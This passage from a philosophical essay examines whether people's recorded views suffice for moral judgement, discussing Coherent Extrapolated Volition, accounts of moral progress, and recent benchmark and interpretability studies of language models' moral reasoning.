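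A more ambitious proposal extrapolates from people's minds. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than its programmers. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that cohere.

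Yudkowsky wanted the machine to discover which of our normal practices will one day horrify people as slavery horrifies us, and he did not trust any programmer to write down the right principles. The machine would weigh wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The 300 abolitionists would have had a better chance under this scheme than in the survey.

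Whether more facts would have changed people's minds about slavery depends on why they accepted it. A planter's wife who believed that the slaves were happy might have changed her mind if she had known what they said among themselves. But John Newton, an English slave trader, knew from experience what slave ships were like. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as a deeply religious man who had no scruples about the trade and looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. More facts of the kind he already had might not have changed his mind. He would probably have condemned the trade sooner if he had spent more of his life among abolitionists, and might have remained content with it until he died if he had spent more of his life among slave traders.

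The machine would therefore need a way to decide which changes in a person count as growth. Yudkowsky's answer is to base this on people's own wishes too, so that the machine extrapolates each person as that person would want. This works if Newton wished to be more merciful, but a trader who wished he were less squeamish would develop in the opposite direction. Where the possible futures diverge, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave the options open, which is prudent but may mean it cannot resolve the disputes in which people most need an answer.

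Checking the result in advance would also be difficult, because an improvement people aren't ready for can look much like decay to them. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake.

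The scheme also starts from all the people now alive, instead of one nation or the programmers' friends, because Yudkowsky thinks this is fair. He writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he does not claim to have got this starting point from data.

### What makes a change an improvement

If approval of slavery falls from 97 to 3 per cent over two centuries, most people call it progress. A rise from 3 to 97 per cent over the same period would be a catastrophe. Both trends are equally smooth and equally easy to extend, so the numbers alone cannot determine which is an improvement.

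People may call a change progress only because it leads to their own views. Suppose a historian scores past societies on ten moral questions, giving one point for each answer that matches her own society's. An early society gets three points, a later one gets six, and her own necessarily gets ten. A planter on the imaginary island could have used the same method to argue that his ancestors had made progress by slowly overcoming foolish doubts about slavery.

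A simple relativist has to say that the first abolitionists were mistaken when they spoke and became right when enough people agreed with them. Few reformers would recognise this as their claim. A relativist who appeals to a society's deeper standards can do better, because the abolitionists could cite principles their opponents also professed, such as treating others as one would wish to be treated. But slaveholders denied that this principle required emancipation.

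Anderson hopes to avoid judging the past by present conclusions, so she judges the process instead, asking whether people corrected for bias and heard from everyone concerned. A slaveholder might complain that this assumes slaves' objections count. But he can't fairly complain if he has defended slavery by saying that slaves are happy, because he has made their feelings part of his own case and they know those feelings better than he does. The argument works less well against a follower of Aristotle, who defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature. Such a person can admit that the slaves are miserable and say that it doesn't matter. To answer him, Anderson needs her moral premise that right principles are ones everybody could accept, which is a good premise but does not come from the history of abolition.

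MacIntyre suggested another test in the second edition of *After Virtue*. A later moral outlook is better than an earlier one if it overcomes the earlier one's failures, as judged by the earlier one's own standards, and can explain why they arose. The planters needed patrols, passes and rewards for the capture of runaways. Abolitionists could easily explain this need, but it was hard to reconcile with the view that slaves were contented. An honest planter could have seen this as a problem for his own view before he accepted anything else the abolitionists believed.

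This test still relies on standards, but present standards have to pass it too. Physicists likewise use current theory to judge that physics has advanced, and they sometimes find that current theory fails by its own standards. If people today say that animals' pain matters but pay farmers to keep pigs in crates too narrow to turn round in, they face the same question that the planters couldn't answer about the patrols.

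## Language models and the use of context

A language model is a program trained on more text than anyone could read to produce further text. Companies usually then adjust it by having people rate its answers. Most of what people know about the planters and the abolitionists comes from writing, and a model's training text probably includes defences of slavery, replies to them, and historians' explanations of why each side believed what it did. Language models have had access to a great deal of the context, culture and history that moral judgement may require.

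Zhu and Lazar recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that researchers used to think a machine could acquire moral understanding only if someone programmed a moral theory into it or found a way for it to learn values from people. Training on internet text and human feedback turned out to produce programs that discuss moral problems in detail. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people rated a model's explanations of why acts were wrong above other people's, especially when the act harmed someone directly. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, participants guessed correctly less than 75 per cent of the time whether a person or a model had written a justification. They favoured the model's justifications in particularly hard moral cases, but were less likely to agree with a justification if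 they believed a machine had written it.

### From good answers to sufficient data

A defender of data-driven ethics can argue from this success that records of what people have said and approved of are enough for moral judgement. Nobody wrote moral rules into the program. It learned from such records, in the form of text and ratings, and it now analyses moral problems at least as well as many people do.

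Unlike the film of the man with the envelope, the training text includes people calling bribery wrong, explaining why a wedding present isn't a bribe, and disagreeing about hard cases. It also includes moral principles, from the Ten Commandments to textbooks on utilitarianism, so nobody had to supply them separately. The argument does not account for these differences. The models' success is evidence against the view that a programmer must write out a moral theory, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that someone has to understand the context of a record before drawing a moral judgement from it, because the people who wrote the text had already supplied much of that understanding.

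The ratings add further judgements. *Governing AI through character*, a study of what Anthropic has published about its model Claude, uses the term "moral compression" for turning people's varied moral views into a principle, label or score that can guide training. Anthropic adds its own judgements when it chooses the principles, prompts and labels. If the raters prefer answers that present both sides, a model will learn to give such answers, and its even-handedness will be evidence of the raters' preferences.

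Users also influence the answers. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* describes an Anthropic analysis of more than 300,000 conversations with Claude, which found that the model usually went along with the user's values and often repeated the user's words for them. It strongly resisted a request in only about 3 per cent of conversations. Going along with users is often harmless, as when someone wants help with a community garden. But an observer who read only the replies could mistake the users' values for the model's.

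### Performance and competence

The argument also assumes that a program that gives good moral analyses must be able to judge well. Haas and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service, explains the distinction with help from the philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. For example, an official who refuses every envelope because his office has a camera is right to refuse a bribe, but he would also refuse an envelope containing the payment for a parking fine.

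Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence, one of which is that a model can imitate good answers without understanding them. Its training data may include the standard test questions and experts' comments on them, so testers need questions that are not in that data. They should also ask each question in several formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

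Another difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if it keeps her surprise party secret. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent judge takes account of the party and ignores the day of the week, so a test has to vary both kinds of detail.

The last difficulty is pluralism, meaning that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that solving this may take a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and do not think a clever question can solve it.

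May doesn't believe that current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone has a more sweeping reason for doubt. He told IBM that a model only predicts the most plausible continuation of a text, and that this "is not moral reasoning". Training does reward prediction, but to predict the next step of a good argument, a program may have to keep track of which facts support the conclusion. In that case it could be predicting and reasoning at once. Haas and colleagues have the stronger position because they say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

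These tests of moral competence still need someone to decide which considerations are relevant. Nobody disputes that it is morally irrelevant whether an act happens on a Monday, but people disagree about whether a man may break a rule for his daughter that he would keep for a stranger. Whoever designs a test that marks one of those answers as the competent one is taking a side in that disagreement.

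### Picking out what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. The great majority used prepared scenarios that draw attention to the morally relevant facts, so the models had less need to identify those facts themselves. Researchers also focused more on the accuracy of the verdicts than on the quality of the reasoning, and most compared the models' answers with a supposedly correct one, although reasonable people may disagree about the case.

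*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps models when irrelevant details have already been removed from a scenario. It compared six leading models with professional philosophers and untrained people on their ability to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain what reasons those features provided, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise when they needed more information. In the first experiment, which used the usual kind of short scenario, the models generally did better than the untrained people. The second used new scenarios that placed the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than the untrained people.

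A prepared version of the envelope case might read, "An official has held back a sick child's papers for three months, and her father offers him money." A less prepared version might mention the weather, the father's new shoes, the length of the queue and, halfway down, a stamp showing that the papers were ready in March. The stamp suggests that the official is extorting money, but a reader has to notice it. Both versions contain the relevant facts, and critics of data-driven ethics are referring to the skill of noticing them when they say that context is more than additional data.

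Kilov and colleagues provide evidence about how well models identify an act and its relevant features, which anyone has to do before predicting or reaching a verdict. Only some of the six models fell behind, and developers have released better ones since, so the result doesn't rule out learning this skill from text. But irrelevant details remain a problem in more recent work. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and others in which incidental emotional content shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

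### Grading the reasoning

A test can also grade the reasons given for a verdict without prescribing the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force oneself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, one for each dilemma. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria that a good analysis should meet or avoid. There are 23,018 criteria in total, weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for something essential. An analysis gets full marks if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative one.

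Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an analysis meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues checked several possible judges against human graders. GPT-5 agreed with the graders slightly better, scoring 77.5 out of 100 to GPT-oss-120b's 76.3, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

Chiu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Larger models were not reliably better at moral reasoning, and good results in mathematics or programming did not predict good results here. On a separate set of 150 examples, each requiring reasoning within one of five moral theories, the models did better with some theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Chiu and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of how companies train models. Nobody has shown that these theories are more likely to be true because models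 handle them better.

To check that the rubrics did not favour one verdict, experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, with one group defending one conclusion and another the opposite. The good essays averaged 0.53 on one side and 0.55 on the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the test is fair, but it also means that a high score doesn't establish what anyone should do. *MoReBench* measures whether a model raises the considerations that trained people think important. This is close to testing whether a machine can predict the convictions that Ross called the data of ethics. More than four fifths of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

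### Models as authors of the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think the low scores on this test underestimate the models. A model that writes an ordinary answer will leave out some considerations it could have mentioned, just as a doctor explaining a diagnosis doesn't list everything she considered. So they asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. GPT-oss-120b then judged whether each of the philosophers' criteria also appeared in the model's rubric.

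| Model | Score for its rubric (%) | Score for its ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Both columns measure agreement with the philosophers' rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the three frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable. The other four are far smaller, but LLaMA 3.1 8B's rubrics covered more of the philosophers' considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

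Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. The result could also arise because the task is easy or the judge is generous. Rubric points such as "considers everyone affected" and "admits uncertainty" suit almost any dilemma. If the rubric for a dilemma about a meal shared much of its content with the rubric for one about medicine, the score would reflect general good advice more than a grasp of the case.

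The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most considerations of their own, and compared their rubrics with those of 11 models. They counted 5,748 cases in which a model's criterion had no counterpart in the philosophers' rubric and 2,542 of the reverse, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. A large part of the models' surplus is advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The counts were nearly equal for consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of roles combined, with 1,448 criteria added by the models and 1,330 by the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additional points may not count as moral considerations.

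They also looked for faults in the philosophers' rubrics. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording where it found a breach, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16 points.

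Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. For example, requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane" tests two things at once, so an answer that mentions only one fails. But the philosophers were instructed to make each criterion specific to the dilemma, and general wording can remove the details that distinguish a perceptive answer from a merely sensible one. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as the largest, or the revised test no longer separates them. Models rewrote the criteria, so independent philosophers would have to compare the two versions to determine how much of the rise in scores was deserved.

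Zhu and Lazar limit their optimistic claim to structured dilemmas that ask for explicit analysis. They say a model could write a good rubric and still fail when it has to find out for itself what matters, so their results are compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues. They add that without comparable human answers, nobody can tell whether agreeing with 60 per cent of a rubric is better or worse than a person would do. The experts' essays offer a rough comparison, since even good ones fell well short of full marks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in any of these experiments, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the lower scores are not a limit on what training on text can achieve.

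### Changing one circumstance at a time

A rubric records which considerations a model mentions, but not whether they affect its verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas in which someone can prevent harm by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers changed some dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, others to describe the victims' suffering vividly, and others to replace strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. They asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options so that accidents of phrasing would largely cancel out.

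A model's shift is the rate at which it broke the rule in the changed dilemma minus the rate at which it did so in the original. If a model kills the leader 20 times in 100 to save strangers and 30 times in 100 to save family, the shift is 0.10. Nearly all the models broke the rule more often in the changed dilemmas, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15. How strictly a model followed rules in the original dilemmas did not predict the size of its shift.

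In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, all three changes also made people more willing to break the rule. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (0.122), then when the suffering was vivid (0.105), and least when the benefits were spelled out (0.083). By contrast, the models on average shifted most for the benefits and least for close relationships. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded most to suffering and relationships.

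A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas but react differently from them when the circumstances changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, the most of any model that Sauter and Schirmer singled out, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes matched people's reactions to benefits and suffering more closely. A researcher who tested only the original dilemmas would have chosen the wrong model for predicting those reactions.

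The survey was small, and it recorded how people react, which may differ from how they should react. The models may give family ties too little weight, or people may give them too much, and a utilitarian and a Confucian would probably disagree about which. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether models can predict people's verdicts and whether they weigh circumstances as people do, but not on how much weight a circumstance deserves.

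### The same dilemma in six languages

Context also changes between languages, and a literal translation can hide this. A Korean reader may not know what Thanksgiving involves or what sort of restaurant Wendy's is. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adapted 345 English dilemmas for speakers of Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi and Malay. A language model drafted the new versions, replacing American institutions with local ones, and native speakers corrected them. For example, the Korean version of a story about Amazon might be about the technology company Naver. The researchers discarded dilemmas that made no sense in a culture, which left 1,852 situations across the six languages.

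Each situation comes with descriptions of people and their values, and the model has to classify an act as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous from one person's point of view. In one story, an ethics commission reprimanded an American fire chief for taking wood from trees his firefighters had cut down. The person judging him values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B accounted only for his duty to uphold standards and answered that punishing him was acceptable.

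Lee and colleagues tested three small models and scored them out of 100, giving equal weight to the three possible answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.2 in English, Chinese and Spanish but 53.4 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. The corresponding averages were 68.6 and 52.8 for Qwen3-8B, and 66.7 and 55.2 for Gemma3-4B. After extra training on reasoning that had led to correct answers, all three models improved in both groups of languages, but a gap of at least 8 points remained.

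The gap may have more to do with language than with culture. Developers have much less training text in Korean, Hindi and Malay. When training in one language improved results in another, the benefit followed similarities between the languages rather than the cultures. Lee and colleagues also treat each language as a single culture, which groups Mexico with Spain. They interpret one model's use of contractarianism in Korean as a reflection of Confucian values. But contractarianism bases morality on agreements between self-interested people, and philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Hobbes. Interpreting this result requires knowledge of both traditions.

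Because the descriptions state each person's values, the dilemmas test whether a model can work out what follows from values someone already holds. A model with a perfect score would be useful for understanding the fire chief's critics, but it could reach opposite conclusions for two of them without determining which was right.

### Whether the model responds to moral content

Outputs alone may not reveal why a model gave an answer, so some researchers have examined what happens inside models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model converts each sentence it processes into long lists of numbers, and the study looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to each concern. The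 patterns were distinct, and they separated online posts in much the way that human readers had labelled them. Strengthening a pattern shifted the model's moral answers in a predictable direction.

Yu and colleagues show that a program can recover moral distinctions from ordinary writing, which supports the claim that data can reveal people's values. The patterns were already present in models that had learned from text but had not yet been adjusted to follow instructions, so human ratings can't be the whole explanation of models' moral distinctions. But the people who wrote the text had already made these distinctions. A writer who calls one act a betrayal and another unfair has already distinguished loyalty from fairness. The finding also doesn't settle whether all five concerns deserve moral weight, and philosophers who base morality on welfare alone would say that not all of them do.

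A pattern that looks moral may also be a response to something simpler. The unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgement of conduct, and contains the word *morally*. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested which of these a model responds to. They wrote pairs of short phrases differing by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five annotators checked the pairs, and 227 remained. The researchers showed these, with and without the word *morally*, to 14 versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

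They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a pair to the other and measured how far this moved the answer. The heads with the largest effect on moral answers had an equally large effect on judgements about rudeness or imprudence when the word *morally* was present. When the word was absent, they affected those judgements slightly more than moral ones. Removing these heads reduced the model's ability to tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct in 400 other scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when ten random heads were removed.

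These models therefore seem to have no separate mechanism for moral judgement. This may not be a defect, since psychologists disagree about whether people have one. It is a bigger problem for researchers who claim to have found a model's moral features. When Liga and colleagues examined patterns that seemed to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, they found that most responded mainly to the word *morally* or *ethically*.

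The models still distinguished a moral fault from bad manners. When the researchers asked which kind of standard applied to a phrase, every model's preferred answer matched the annotators' 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Suppressing the information about moral standards weakened the moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested this way. This fits Yu and colleagues' findings, and suggests that the models can recognise a moral matter even though they use much the same parts to judge a theft as to judge a rude remark. The same heads also matter when the cue word is missing, which is hard to explain if the answers depend only on cue words. But the effects of suppressing the moral information are small, and they do not show that larger models work in the same way.

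Researchers can also change these patterns. Sauter and Schirmer developed a way to make a model more or less sensitive to circumstances by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. They suggest that a legal system might need a model that follows rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need one that responds to feelings and relationships. If the father with the envelope asked both models whether it was acceptable to pay to get his daughter's papers, they could give him opposite advice, so the company that sets them up has to decide how much his daughter's illness should count.
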